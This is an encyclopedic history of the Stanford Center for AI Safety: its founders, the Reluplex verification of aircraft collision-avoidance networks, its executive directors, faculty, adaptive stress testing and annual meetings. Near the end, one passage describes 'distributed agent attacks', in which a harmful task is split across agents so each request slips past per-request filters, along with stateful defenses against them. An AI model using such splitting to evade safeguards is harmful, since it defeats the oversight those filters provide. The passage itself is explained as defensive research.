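# Stanford Center for AI Safety: founding, directors and institutional structure

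## How the center began in 2018 and who founded it

The Stanford Center for AI Safety, which also uses the name SAFE, is a research center in Stanford University's School of Engineering. It began around 2018 with four professors, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Mykel Kochenderfer and Dorsa Sadigh. Its members develop methods for building AI systems that behave safely and for checking that they do. They apply these methods to aircraft, driverless vehicles and, more recently, language models.

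The Stanford center is separate from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco whose stated mission is to reduce societal-scale risks from AI. The *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, says CAIS became active around July or August 2022 and warns readers not to confuse the two organizations.

Professors who join a university research center usually keep their posts, students and laboratories in their own departments. The center gives them a common name, shared events and a way to raise money together. The Stanford center runs an industrial affiliates program, in which companies pay a yearly fee to support research and meet faculty and students, under university rules on openness. Professors also work across departments through courtesy appointments, which give them a second title in another department while they keep their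 main post. Kochenderfer, for instance, belongs to Aeronautics and Astronautics and has held a courtesy title in Computer Science.

### The evidence for 2018

The timeline dates the center by its website because no launch announcement was found. The oldest copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, is from 25 October 2018. The site was online by then but may have opened weeks or months earlier, and the professors may have used the name before they had a site.

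Kochenderfer's faculty profile at Stanford University gives the only start date for any of the four: "Co-Director, Center for AI Safety (2018 - Present)". It gives no month, but it is independent of the web archive and agrees with it, so the year is fairly secure. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a university-wide institute, held an evening on AI and safety on 16 January 2020. The speakers' biographies in Stanford HAI's *HAI Monthly Community Building Reception* (2020) list Kochenderfer as co-director of the center. Barrett also spoke, but his biography does not mention the center, so it does not help date his own role.

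The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective corporate members, lists Dill as a co-author of a "SAFE whitepaper" but does not give the paper's date or its other authors. The month the center began therefore remains unknown.

### The four professors

The founders' names come from an undated membership document in which the Stanford Center for AI Safety describes its team as four Stanford professors and their research groups. The document does not use the word "founder". That the four started the center is an inference from the shortness of the list, since the 2026 brochure still includes all of them among a much larger faculty. The current version of the document cannot date from 2018, because it lists Anthony Corso, who was executive director from 2021, as the contact. However, the email link behind his name still leads to a different Stanford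 address, so someone probably updated an older text and missed the link.

Dill and Barrett, both in Computer Science, brought formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range. Dill had applied it to hardware, communication protocols and software. Barrett specialized in the automated reasoning that carries out such proofs. His doctoral dissertation introduced an approach now called satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. An SMT solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or shows that no such values exist. Barrett had also collaborated at Intel on a theorem prover for checking properties of microprocessors, and later helped build commercial hardware verification tools at 0-In Design Automation.

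Before joining the Stanford faculty in 2013, Kochenderfer worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on air traffic models and collision avoidance. Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025) recounts that this work led to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends maneuvers to the pilot. The system cannot locate other aircraft exactly or know what their pilots will do next, so engineers compute its strategy from a probabilistic model of both. At Stanford, Kochenderfer directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), which works on the same kind of decisions under uncertainty for drones, air traffic control and automated driving.

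Sadigh, in Computer Science and Electrical Engineering, designs algorithms for autonomous systems that must interact safely with people. A driver may brake or speed up in response to an automated car, so the car's software cannot assume that other drivers will follow fixed paths. Sadigh also has a connection to AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, where the Center for Human-Compatible AI lists her among the alumni on its *People* page, as a doctoral student from 2012 to 2017.

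The four could have come together as a Stanford group only within a narrow period, since Barrett arrived in September 2016 and Sadigh was a student until 2017. Dill retired in 2017, according to his faculty page, Stanford University's *David Dill*, though he continued to collaborate with researchers. The dates suggest that Dill, one of the center's four original professors, was already emeritus when it opened.

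### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Three of the four founders, Clark Barrett, David Dill and Mykel Kochenderfer, had published *Reluplex* with Guy Katz and Kyle Julian in 2017. *Reluplex* combined Kochenderfer's work on aircraft with Barrett's and Dill's work on proofs. No source presents the paper as the reason for founding the center, but it is a good example of the work the center set out to do.

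Its test case was ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The system originally chose its advice from a table of scores that took up about two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's onboard computers. To approximate the table in less than three megabytes, researchers had trained 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft would lose vertical separation. Each network took five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. Each returned five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and the others for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system followed the advice with the lowest score.

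A compressed network that matches the table closely at the points where engineers compare them may still give bad advice between those points, and with five continuous inputs nobody can test every encounter. Reluplex lets the user state a property, such as "in this region of inputs the network never advises clear of conflict", and then searches the region for an input that breaks it. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for the whole region.

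The difficulty comes from the network's rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But each ACAS Xu network had 300 ReLUs, in six layers of 50, which allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

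Reluplex avoids trying them one by one. It gives every unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first ignores the ReLU rule that connects them, requiring only that the output is not negative. This leaves a set of linear conditions. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, either finds values that satisfy them or shows that there are none, in which case the proof is finished. If it finds values, the solver checks each unit against the ReLU rule. Where a unit breaks the rule, the solver changes one of its two values to fit the other and uses simplex to adjust the rest. The solver splits the problem in two only when the same unit keeps breaking the rule, with the unit on in one branch and off in the other. It also narrows the range of each variable as it runs, which often shows that a unit can only be on, or only off, and needs no split.

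A network with a single unit is enough to show the procedure. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1. The unit receives b = 2x − 1 and outputs f = max(0, b), and the network's output is y = 3 − f. The property to prove is that y never falls below 2. To disprove this, the solver must find an x between 0 and 1 for which y < 2, which means f > 1.

If the solver ignores the ReLU rule, it can pick x = 0, b = −1 and f = 1.5, so that y = 1.5. These values satisfy every linear condition, but a ReLU with input −1 outputs 0, not 1.5. Raising b to 1.5 would require x = 1.25, which is outside the range. Lowering f to 0 gives y = 3, which no longer breaks the property. The solver therefore considers two cases. When the unit is on, f equals 2x − 1, which is at most 1. When it is off, f is 0. Neither case allows f > 1, so the property is true for every x between 0 and 1. If the range had run up to 1.5, raising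 b to 1.5 would have worked, since x = 1.25 gives b = f = 1.5 and y = 1.5. The solver would have returned that x as a counterexample.

The results on the real networks were mixed. Katz and colleagues proved, for 42 of the 45 networks, that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For some of the ten properties they examined, the solver found inputs that broke the property, and some runs reached the time limit without an answer. They also checked adversarial robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input could change the advice. By their account, the networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified. The proofs covered only the networks' scores, so they don't account for a sensor that reports the wrong distance or a property that leaves out a dangerous situation.

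According to the center's 2026 brochure, the Reluplex paper won the 2024 award of the Computer Aided Verification conference, and Barrett's current biography, Stanford University's *Clark Barrett*, lists him among that year's winners. Later verifiers have superseded the technique and handle networks with millions of parameters. For language models, Kochenderfer described validation by simulation in the 2025 HAI interview, which builds a case for safety but gives no hard guarantee.

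### The original mission and topics

In the four-professor membership document, the center gives its mission as developing "rigorous techniques for building safe and trustworthy AI systems" and establishing confidence in how they behave, so that society can adopt them successfully. The center's rationale is that engineers understand the algorithms that train AI systems quite well, but people find it very hard to reason about the resulting systems, and that this is not good enough for safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or cause serious damage.

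The state of the document makes it uncertain whether this was the 2018 wording, but it may well be, because the center has changed its texts little over the years. The mission sentence is still on the university's events page for the center, *Center of AI Safety (SAFE)*, above events from September 2025, and the 2026 brochure's statement of philosophy repeats the reasoning about machine-learned systems word for word.

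The same document divides the research into three topics. The first, formal techniques, covers writing precise specifications for systems with AI components, verifying such systems, analyzing their adversarial robustness and generating test cases automatically. Reluplex belongs to this topic. Precise specifications can be hard to write. "Never advise clear of conflict when an aircraft is approaching head-on" can be expressed as inequalities on five numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula for "there is a pedestrian in this image".

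The next topic, learning and control, covers systems that must act while still learning. A robot that learns by trial and error could try something dangerous, so researchers look for ways for it to explore and plan within safe limits. Kochenderfer's and Sadigh's earlier work is largely in this area.

The center's transparency topic covered fairness, explainable and accountable AI, and the diagnosis and repair of systems with AI components. This topic has the weakest connection to the four professors, since the document's short descriptions of their research mention verification, decision-making and interaction with people, but not fairness or explanation. The center's agenda seems to have been somewhat broader than its first members' specialties. In 2026, the center's website still lists all three topics among its five research areas, with formal techniques listed as "Formal Methods".

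The center was still new when Stanford started HAI, a far larger AI venture. Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* is dated 18 October 2018, a week before the oldest archived copy of the center's website. HAI formally launched at a symposium on 18 March 2019, with philosopher John Etchemendy and computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as its leaders and 200 participating faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools. Amy Adams's launch announcement, *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, lists the Center for AI Safety among the organizations the institute would partner with, along with AI4All, AI100, the AI Index and the Center for the Study of Language and Information. It does not give the terms of the partnership or describe the center as part of HAI.

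## Executive directors and a growing faculty, 2019 to 2025

Professors lead the center, and an executive director runs its operations and deals with companies. Three people held the executive director post between 2021 and February 2026, a fourth almost certainly did, and a fifth may have done similar work earlier. No source gives the full succession or the exact date of any handover.

| Person | Term | Strength of the evidence |
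|---|---|---|
| Steve Eglash | Before 2021, if at all | Weak: one email link, no source for the title |
| Anthony Corso | 2021 to 2024 | Strong |
| Duncan Eddy | 2024 to about April 2025 | Strong for the title and years, weaker for the months |
| Mansur Arief | Probably from spring 2025 until at least September | Moderate: one source for the title, with dates that conflict with other records |
| Kiana Jafari | In post by 5 February 2026 | Strong for the title, no start date |

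### The evidence for each director

A leftover email link in the Stanford Center for AI Safety's older membership document opens a message to Eglash's Stanford address, so Eglash was probably the contact for companies before Corso.

Eglash's job at the time would have suited that role. In May 2019 Eglash wrote Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI*. Its author note lists Eglash as HAI's director of research, responsible for research programs and external partnerships. The article covers verification, bias and safe autonomous systems, which are close to the center's three topics, and names twelve Stanford professors, including all four founders, but it doesn't mention the center. Eglash's later Stanford University profile, *Stephen Eglash*, lists five Stanford programs that Eglash helped create, including HAI and a joint AI research center with Toyota, but not the Center for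 AI Safety. Eglash may have handled the center's corporate contacts as part of the HAI job, without a separate title.

Corso finished a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford in 2021, became executive director that year and held the post until 2024. Stanford University's *Anthony Corso* confirms his title but gives no dates.

The 2024 membership document lists Eddy in place of Corso. In an interview published on the Library of Congress's blog, Eddy spoke to Emmi Pargament, an intern at the library, about leaving the post. Pargament writes in *Artificial Intelligence Safety* that Eddy was no longer executive director "as of [April 2025]". An editor supplied the bracketed month, so Eddy may have left somewhat earlier.

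Two other pages seem to contradict this. A press release by Torc (2025), a self-driving truck company that had joined the center, quotes Eddy as "Director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety" on 17 June 2025. An undated Stanford profile, Mineral-X's *Duncan Eddy*, describes Eddy as the current executive director. Eddy's own statement is better evidence than either, because companies often collect quotations weeks before they publish a press release, and universities are slow to update profiles.

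Arief's title appears only on the website of a later employer, King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals (KFUPM) in Saudi Arabia. KFUPM's *Dr. Mansur Maturidi Arief* lists "Executive Director of Center for AI Safety, 2023 - 2025" under Arief's previous institution. Those dates overlap with Corso's term and all of Eddy's, but they match Arief's whole stay at Stanford, which began in June 2023 according to Arief's personal website. Arief's 2024 biography, *Mansur Arief*, mentions a postdoctoral post and several industry projects but no directorship. KFUPM probably attached the dates of the whole stay to the last title Arief held at Stanford.

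The program for the September 2025 meeting, the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Annual Meeting 2025* (2025), supports this reading. Arief gives the welcome and the closing remarks, the second under the heading "Staying Connected with Stanford AI Safety". Eddy gives a ten-minute presentation on a research project, and Jafari moderates a panel on international cooperation and policy. The program lists no title for any of the three, but one would expect the person running the center to open and close the meeting.

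Jafari had become executive director by February 2026, but the evidence does not show how much earlier the handover could have happened. The Stanford Center for AI Safety names Jafari in the role in its brochure of 5 February 2026, which suggests a handover after the September meeting. However, the brochure still gives 22 September 2025 as the date of the next annual meeting, so part of the text was written before that meeting. Jafari's name could have been in that older text, in which case Arief's term was very short.

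### What the job involved and why Eddy left it

Eddy told Pargament that the executive director's job was to represent the research of Stanford professors and students to interested companies. In its 2024 membership document, the center invites companies to contact Eddy or any of the professors. A company that wants to test a driverless vehicle, for example, may not know which laboratory works on the problem, and the executive director can put it in touch with the right people.

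Eddy had come to the post from industry. While leading spacecraft operations at Capella Space, a radar satellite company, Eddy persuaded the company to allow time to finish a Stanford doctorate on planning satellite tasks. Eddy then worked at Amazon, first on its Project Kuiper satellite network and later in its cloud computing division. Eddy resigned when the division turned to generative AI, and called Mykel Kochenderfer, who had supervised the doctorate, for advice. Kochenderfer offered Eddy a research job at Stanford while Eddy decided what to do next.

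Eddy was drawn to research while serving as executive director, telling Pargament, "I actually want to be doing this research, not necessarily just representing it." Eddy applied for grants and by April 2025 had raised enough to work on research full time. Eddy left the executive director job but stayed at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, whose *Our People* page lists Eddy as a postdoctoral scholar in 2026.

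Corso and Eddy had both been doctoral students in Kochenderfer's laboratory, SISL, and were postdocs there while serving as executive director. Arief, who had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, was also a SISL postdoc under Kochenderfer. For about four years, the center seems to have chosen executive directors from the early-career researchers in one co-director's group, who did the job alongside their own research.

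This made the laboratory important to the center's daily work, but Kochenderfer did not necessarily choose the directors alone, nor did SISL necessarily set the agenda for everyone else. No source describes how the center made the appointments or who paid the salaries. A postdoc who already knew the research and wanted a part-time role may have been the easiest person to appoint. Corso's Stanford profile lists an appointment with "AI Safety Affiliates" separately from one with Kochenderfer's program.

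In an interview with Stanford University (2025), Kochenderfer said that the AI community had put most of its effort into building systems and relatively little into evaluating them rigorously before deployment. He said his laboratory, SISL, and the center both aimed to develop quantitative tools for validating such systems. That aim fits SISL's work well, but by then the center's faculty also included people with quite different interests.

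### From four professors to fifteen

The older membership document lists four professors, and the 2024 version lists fifteen. The table below shows where the eleven new members worked, and a note under it explains one correction.

| Department or school | In the list of four | Added by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Science | Clark Barrett, David Dill, Dorsa Sadigh | Emma Brunskill, Sanmi Koyejo, Azalia Mirhoseini, Diyi Yang |
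| Aeronautics and Astronautics | Mykel Kochenderfer | Grace Gao, Marco Pavone, Mac Schwager |
| Management Science and Engineering | None | Charles Eesley |
| Law | None | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar |
| Medicine | None | Steve Luby |
| Biomedical Data Science | None | James Zou |

The Stanford Center for AI Safety's 2024 document lists Koyejo and Mirhoseini under Management Science and Engineering, while its 2026 brochure and people page list both under Computer Science. The 2024 listing is more likely a mistake than a sign of a change of departments, because the document's link for Koyejo leads to a Computer Science web page. The document also misspells Mirhoseini's first name.

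With that correction, eleven of the fifteen belonged to the center's two original departments. Some of the newcomers did work close to the founders'. Gao studies secure navigation for aircraft and robots, Pavone and Schwager study how to control autonomous vehicles and groups of robots, and Brunskill works on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without taking unacceptable risks.

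Koyejo and Zou brought expertise in fairness and reliable machine learning, which the original group lacked, although fairness was already on its agenda. Yang works on language processing that takes social context into account, and Mirhoseini works on large-scale and self-improving AI systems. The other three came from more distant fields: Cuéllar from administrative law and technology regulation, Eesley from the use of AI in financial systems, and Luby from epidemiology and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival).

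The wider membership also included people with different concerns. Luby studies catastrophes, while Eddy told Pargament that an AI takeover was "very far down my list" of worries. Eddy was more concerned about how people use existing tools, and gave the example of programmers losing their skills because AI writes their code.

It is unclear when the eleven joined. The list of four appears in a document that names Corso, so the center was still circulating it in 2021 or later. Nearly all the growth may have taken place between 2021 and 2024, or someone may have changed the contact's name without updating the list of professors. The document still links to Eglash, so whoever edited it was not thorough. Pavone and Zou were at least working on related problems by May 2019, since Eglash's article describes Pavone's research on how cars merge in traffic and Zou's on gender bias in language data.

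The faculty nearly quadrupled, but the center did not change the wording of its three research topics (formal techniques, learning and control, and transparency) or their nine subheadings. These topics still fit the work of about half of the newcomers. Brunskill's research, for instance, fits "safe exploration and learning", and Zou's fits "fairness in AI". But no heading covers regulation, financial systems, existential risk or the particular problems of language models.

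The center therefore seems to have recruited people without first planning a new program for them, which would have been easy because it can add a name without agreeing on a common project. The text may also have gone unchanged through neglect, since it served as a practical guide for corporate members and few people had a reason to rewrite it. Either way, the 2024 list is better evidence of which professors were willing to associate with the center than of what they did together.

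### Adaptive stress testing

Eddy left the executive post to research adaptive stress testing, a method of finding failures in systems that rarely fail. Several generations of SISL researchers have worked on it.

Formal verification, the founders' first joint subject, gives proofs but is hard to apply to large systems. According to Stanford HAI's 2019 article, even for the small collision-avoidance networks in the Reluplex study, the solver needed 1.5 hours to prove one property and 11 hours to find a counterexample to another. A driverless car also relies on cameras, maps and planning software and drives among unpredictable people, and nobody can write all of that as equations for a solver. Engineers can simulate the driving, but a well-designed car may pass safely through thousands of random simulations without revealing its weaknesses.

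Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to direct the search for failures. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns which actions earn the most. The car's software stays fixed, and the program controls the conditions the car faces, such as sensor errors or pedestrians' movements. The program earns a high reward when the car fails.

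A reward for failure alone would produce useless results, because almost any car will crash if every sensor breaks at once. The method therefore also takes into account how probable each disturbance is. If the disturbances in a simulation are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and p(xᵢ) is the probability of each one given what has happened so far, the program looks for a sequence that ends in failure and makes this sum as large as possible:

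log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest sum is the most likely way for the system to fail. A run that ends safely receives a penalty. Designers often reduce this penalty for a near miss to guide the program toward a failure.

Suppose a car measures its distance to an obstacle four times and brakes according to the average. The measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 meter. The car crashes if the average is at least 1.5 meters too long, meaning the four errors add up to at least 6 meters. In random simulations, this happens about once in 740 runs.

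A crash can result from one error of 6 meters and three perfect measurements, or from four errors of 1.5 meters each. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 meter, each one lowers the sum of log-likelihoods by half its square. The single large error lowers the sum by 18 and the four smaller ones lower it by 4.5 in total, so the second failure is about 730,000 times as likely (e to the power of 13.5). A program that counted only crashes might report the 6-meter error, whereas adaptive stress testing favors the four smaller errors, which engineers have far more reason to fix.

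This example is simple enough to solve by hand. In a realistic simulation, the program must choose many disturbances in sequence, and the effect of each depends on how the car reacted to the earlier ones. The program learns from repeated runs and requires no information about how the car's software works internally.

A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. The results also depend on the simulator and the probabilities engineers assign to the disturbances. If engineers underestimate how often a sensor drifts, the method may rank a common failure as a rare one. The search may also keep finding one kind of crash and miss others.

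Eddy told Pargament that Ritchie Lee, later a research scientist at NASA, started this work as a doctoral student in SISL. Corso and Harrison Delecki, also graduate students there, developed the technique further, and Eddy continued Delecki's work on autonomous vehicles. Two of the center's executive directors, Corso and Eddy, thus worked on the same line of research, which helps explain how they could present it to companies. Stanford HAI's *Duncan Eddy* describes a further step in which researchers, after finding the most likely failures, train the AI model to withstand them.

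Eddy has since extended the approach to language models, with a two-year grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, for free and open-source testing tools. The project gives priority to failures likely to come up in ordinary use, such as a harmful answer to a common question, while many other testers look for elaborate prompts that break a model's safeguards. At the September 2025 meeting, Houjun Liu, a master's student working on safeguards for language models, had a poster on ASTRA-RL, a project that applies adaptive stress testing to AI models.

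## The center in 2026: leadership, place in the university and research agenda

Clark Barrett, Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer are co-directors of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, according to a copy of its people page from 23 November 2026. The page also lists a staff of three. Kiana Jafari is executive director, Lea Hadzic leads research communications and Amelia Hardy directs industry partnerships. The executive director used to deal with companies, so Hardy's title suggests that the center has divided the work. The staff also do research. Jafari, for example, studies teamwork between people and AI agents and the governance of those agents.

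Gao is the only co-director who was not one of the original four professors. According to Stanford University's *Grace Gao*, she leads the Navigation and Autonomous Vehicles Laboratory (NAV Lab), which studies how aircraft, cars and space robots can determine their position. Calculating a position is difficult, and so is estimating how wrong it might be. In a city, for instance, satellite signals bounce off buildings. A reflection that adds 30 meters to a signal's path delays it by a tenth of a microsecond, and the receiver then calculates that the satellite is 30 meters farther away than it is. An error in a car's position may cause an otherwise safe driving program to steer into a wall.

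No source gives the date Gao became co-director. An older Stanford University biography, which mentions a 2023 teaching award, does not include the title, but the center's February 2026 brochure does. Gao probably took the post between the two, although the biography may have omitted the title. The 2024 membership document does not narrow the range, because it does not use the title for anyone.

It is also unclear whether David Dill or Dorsa Sadigh was ever a co-director. No source lists either in that role, and the center now lists both as affiliated faculty. Dill is emeritus. Stanford University's *Dorsa Sadigh* lists no post at the center and shows Sadigh on partial leave from June 2025 to May 2027. Gao may have replaced one of them or joined the existing leadership.

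### Where the center sits in Stanford

In its 2026 brochure, the Stanford Center for AI Safety describes itself as part of the School of Engineering. Gao and Kochenderfer are in Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Barrett is in Computer Science. The affiliated faculty stay in their own departments.

Kochenderfer's SISL and Gao's NAV Lab take part in the Stanford Center for AI Safety through the professors who run them. The center's 2024 membership document describes the team as professors "and their research groups", and no source mentions a separate agreement with either laboratory.

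Barrett also directs Stanford's Center for Automated Reasoning. Two of its postdocs, Pei Huang and Min Wu, and two of its doctoral students, Samuel Akinwande and Scott Viteri, also belong to the AI safety center, but none of its other three professors does. The link between the two centers therefore seems to depend on Barrett and people who work with him.

The connection with HAI is more official, since Stanford HAI lists the center as a research partner and the center's brochure lists HAI as an affiliated organization. The center is not part of HAI, however, and a November 2026 copy of HAI's *Centers & Labs* does not list it among the institute's own centers.

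An older, undated page, Stanford HAI's *Research Centers & Partners*, did list the center under "HAI Centers and Labs". That heading also covered AI4ALL and the Center for the Study of Language and Information, which HAI described as partners when it launched in 2019, so HAI probably narrowed its categories without changing its relationship with the center. The university is now combining HAI with the Stanford Data Science initiative under the HAI name, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute*. Kochenderfer, Sadigh and Rob Reich, a professor of social ethics who joined the center's list in 2026, are HAI senior fellows.

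The brochure also lists the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a program on threats to humanity's survival, as an affiliated organization. Two of SERI's co-directors, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards, are affiliated faculty at the center. Max Lamparth, a postdoc at the center, teaches an introduction to AI governance that SERI includes in its course list. The terms of the HAI and SERI affiliations are unpublished, so it is not known whether either involves money or formal duties.

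### Faculty changes since 2024

Of the fifteen professors on the 2024 list, only Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a law professor, had gone by February 2026. No source explains why. By then the center had added five others:

- Somil Bansal (Aeronautics and Astronautics) develops methods that keep autonomous systems out of dangerous states.
- Jose Blanchet (Management Science and Engineering) studies decisions that remain good when the data change.
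- Carlos Guestrin (Computer Science) works on responsible AI.
- Madeleine Udell (Management Science and Engineering) works on interpretable machine learning and fairness.
- Nina Vasan (Psychiatry) studies the effects of AI on mental health.

The brochure lists sixteen affiliated faculty besides the three co-directors. A copy of the people page from October 2026 lists eighteen, adding Reich and Edwards. By 23 November the page also included Tina Hernandez-Boussard, an associate dean at the medical school who works on bias in healthcare algorithms, for a total of nineteen. With the co-directors, the center then had 22 professors, thirteen of them in Computer Science or Aeronautics and Astronautics, compared with eleven of fifteen in 2024. All three people who joined during 2026 came from outside those two departments.

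The page is less reliable about people who have left or changed positions. It still lists Sydney Katz and Robert Moss as postdocs, although both now run a company, and Sadigh as an assistant professor, although the title on Sadigh's own profile is associate professor. A recently added name is therefore better evidence of an active connection than an old one.

### From three research topics to five

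The center's original topics were formal techniques, learning and control, and transparency. In 2026 it has two different lists of five topics, one on its home page, *Advancing Safe & Trustworthy AI*, and one in its brochure. The table shows roughly how they correspond.

| Original topic | Website | Brochure |
|---|---|---|
| Formal techniques | Formal Methods | Verification, Validation & Assurance |
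| Learning and control | Learning & Control | Autonomous & Safety-Critical Systems |
| Transparency | Transparency | Trustworthy AI, Governance & Policy (in part) |
| None | AI Governance & Policy | Trustworthy AI, Governance & Policy |
| None | Human-AI Interaction | Human-AI Collaboration & Oversight |
| None | None | Foundation Model Safety |

Both lists add policy and the relationship between people and AI. Only the brochure has a heading for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Under that heading, the center lists alignment, resistance to adversarial inputs and safe deployment. The website's description of formal methods refers to "conventional software and hardware systems" and does not mention neural networks, although the center's founders were already verifying them in 2017.

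The center's mission statement has changed too. The older version, still on HAI's partner page, was about developing rigorous techniques so that society could adopt AI successfully. In the new one, the center "leads research, education, and policy" to make AI safe and beneficial for humanity. Adoption is no longer the stated aim, and policy is now part of the center's own work.

These statements are partly advertising, especially in a brochure for companies, and the projects have changed less. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Research*, in a copy from July 2026, describes four flagship projects:

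- a set of measures for assessing whether an AI system is responsible
- a tool that groups the images on which vision models disagree, to help auditors find weaknesses
- safe navigation with maps that neural networks build
- proofs that a neural network will steer a vehicle safely

None of the descriptions mentions language models.

The work on steering comes closest to what the founders did with Reluplex. It uses a neural Lyapunov barrier certificate, a function V that assigns a number to each state of the vehicle. V must be low in every starting state and high in every unsafe one, and it must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the vehicle reaches its goal. Because V starts low and keeps falling, the vehicle can never enter an unsafe state and must reach its goal within a limited number of steps.

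Suppose a cart starts at most 1 meter from a charging point, must never be more than 2 meters away, and has to get within 0.1 meters. Its controller halves the distance at each step, and V is the distance. V is at most 1 at the start and above 2 in every unsafe position. While the cart is more than 0.1 meters away, each step lowers V by more than 0.05. The cart is therefore always safe and arrives within 18 steps, because 18 reductions of 0.05 bring V from 1 down to 0.1. It needs no more than four steps, but the certificate guarantees safety and arrival from every starting position without simulation.

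Nobody can guess a suitable V for a real vehicle, because it must account for speed, heading and obstacles. The researchers therefore train two neural networks together, one to steer and one to calculate V. A verifier such as Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, then searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, the researchers train the networks further on that state. If it proves that none exists, the guarantee holds, provided that the researchers' model of the vehicle's motion is accurate.

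The students' research descriptions also suggest that foundation models are still a minority interest at the center, though the descriptions may be out of date. Of the 39 students on the November people page, four list language models or AI alignment as their subject, and another two work on foundation models in robots or other autonomous systems. Four work on navigation on or around the Moon.

Kochenderfer's own group began moving toward language models before the 2026 brochure. In the 2025 HAI interview, he called validating these models a major focus of the group's research. Schmidt Sciences' *Mykel Kochenderfer* names him as the leader of a project on language model safety, probably the one Duncan Eddy works on. Kochenderfer also wrote a policy brief with Hardy, Lamparth, doctoral student Anka Reuel and others on what makes a good AI benchmark. They developed a framework for judging the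 quality of benchmarks and used it to score 24 of them, according to Stanford HAI's *Mykel Kochenderfer*.

### The 2025 and 2026 annual meetings

The change is much clearer in the center's choice of speakers. For its meeting on 22 September 2025, it scheduled talks by Chen Wu of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis; Riccardo Mariani of the chip company NVIDIA; and Jerry Lopez of the self-driving truck company Torc. Mariani's subject was the safety of "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. Bansal spoke about autonomous systems in unfamiliar conditions and Barrett about generating computer code that can be verified. The agenda also included a panel on international policy and a few posters on language models and AI agents.

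At the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026*, scheduled for 5 October 2026, Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, was due to explain how the company controls access to its Claude models and monitors their use. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at the language model developer Cohere, was to speak about the social setting in which such models operate. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, was to discuss the evaluation of AI companions. The program includes no vehicle manufacturer or driverless car company.

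The topic for Hamed Hassani of the University of Pennsylvania was "distributed agent attacks" and "stateful defenses". In a distributed attack, someone divides a harmful task among several AI agents or conversations so that each part looks harmless. One agent might ask which software a company uses, another how that software fails and a third how to write a program that makes it fail. A filter that examines each request separately may allow all three, but a stateful defense keeps a record of the requests and can recognize the combination.

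The program still included physical systems, in a session on continuous safety monitoring by the two former postdocs, Katz and Moss. They founded Valgo, which estimates the risk of deploying autonomous machines so that insurers can cover them. Student Houjun Liu was to follow up the 2025 poster with a talk on adaptive stress testing for language models.

Two programs are a small sample, and a center's guests depend partly on who is available. There is no known recording or report of the 2026 meeting. Its program marks the schedule as subject to change and gives no title for Hernandez-Boussard's talk, so it is evidence of whom the center invited but not of what they said. The 2025 meeting is better documented. Stanford University's *Stanford Center for AI Safety Annual Meeting 2025* lists it as a past event, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *News & Events* has a section for its highlights.

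### Courses

The center's teaching has broadened, but eight of the thirteen courses in the 2026 brochure still cover navigation, control, robotics, decisions under uncertainty or the validation of safety-critical systems. The others include Vasan's course on AI and mental health, Guestrin's on ethics and Lamparth's CS120, an introduction to AI safety. Stanford University describes CS120 as a course on interpretability, robustness and evaluation that also considers possible future risks and how people might oversee intelligent systems.

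By October 2026 the Stanford Center for AI Safety had added a course on the law, policy and institutions of AI governance to its list. Reich, Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo teach it with Nate Persily, who is not on the center's faculty list. The course brings law back into the center's program after Cuéllar's departure.

The lists show what members teach, and many of the courses would exist without the center. Both lists are partly out of date, as they still include Gao's Navigation for Autonomous Systems, which she last taught in winter 2025, according to her profile. The validation course is more closely related to the center's purpose. Kochenderfer described it in 2025 as the first of its kind at Stanford, and Katz, who now teaches it, co-wrote the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* with him.

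### How people at the center see the risks

Kochenderfer told Stanford HAI that the worry behind the textbook was that "we will become prematurely dependent on these systems before they're properly understood". Part of the problem is the amount of testing required. Engineers need to observe many failures to estimate how often a system fails, and a good system produces very few.

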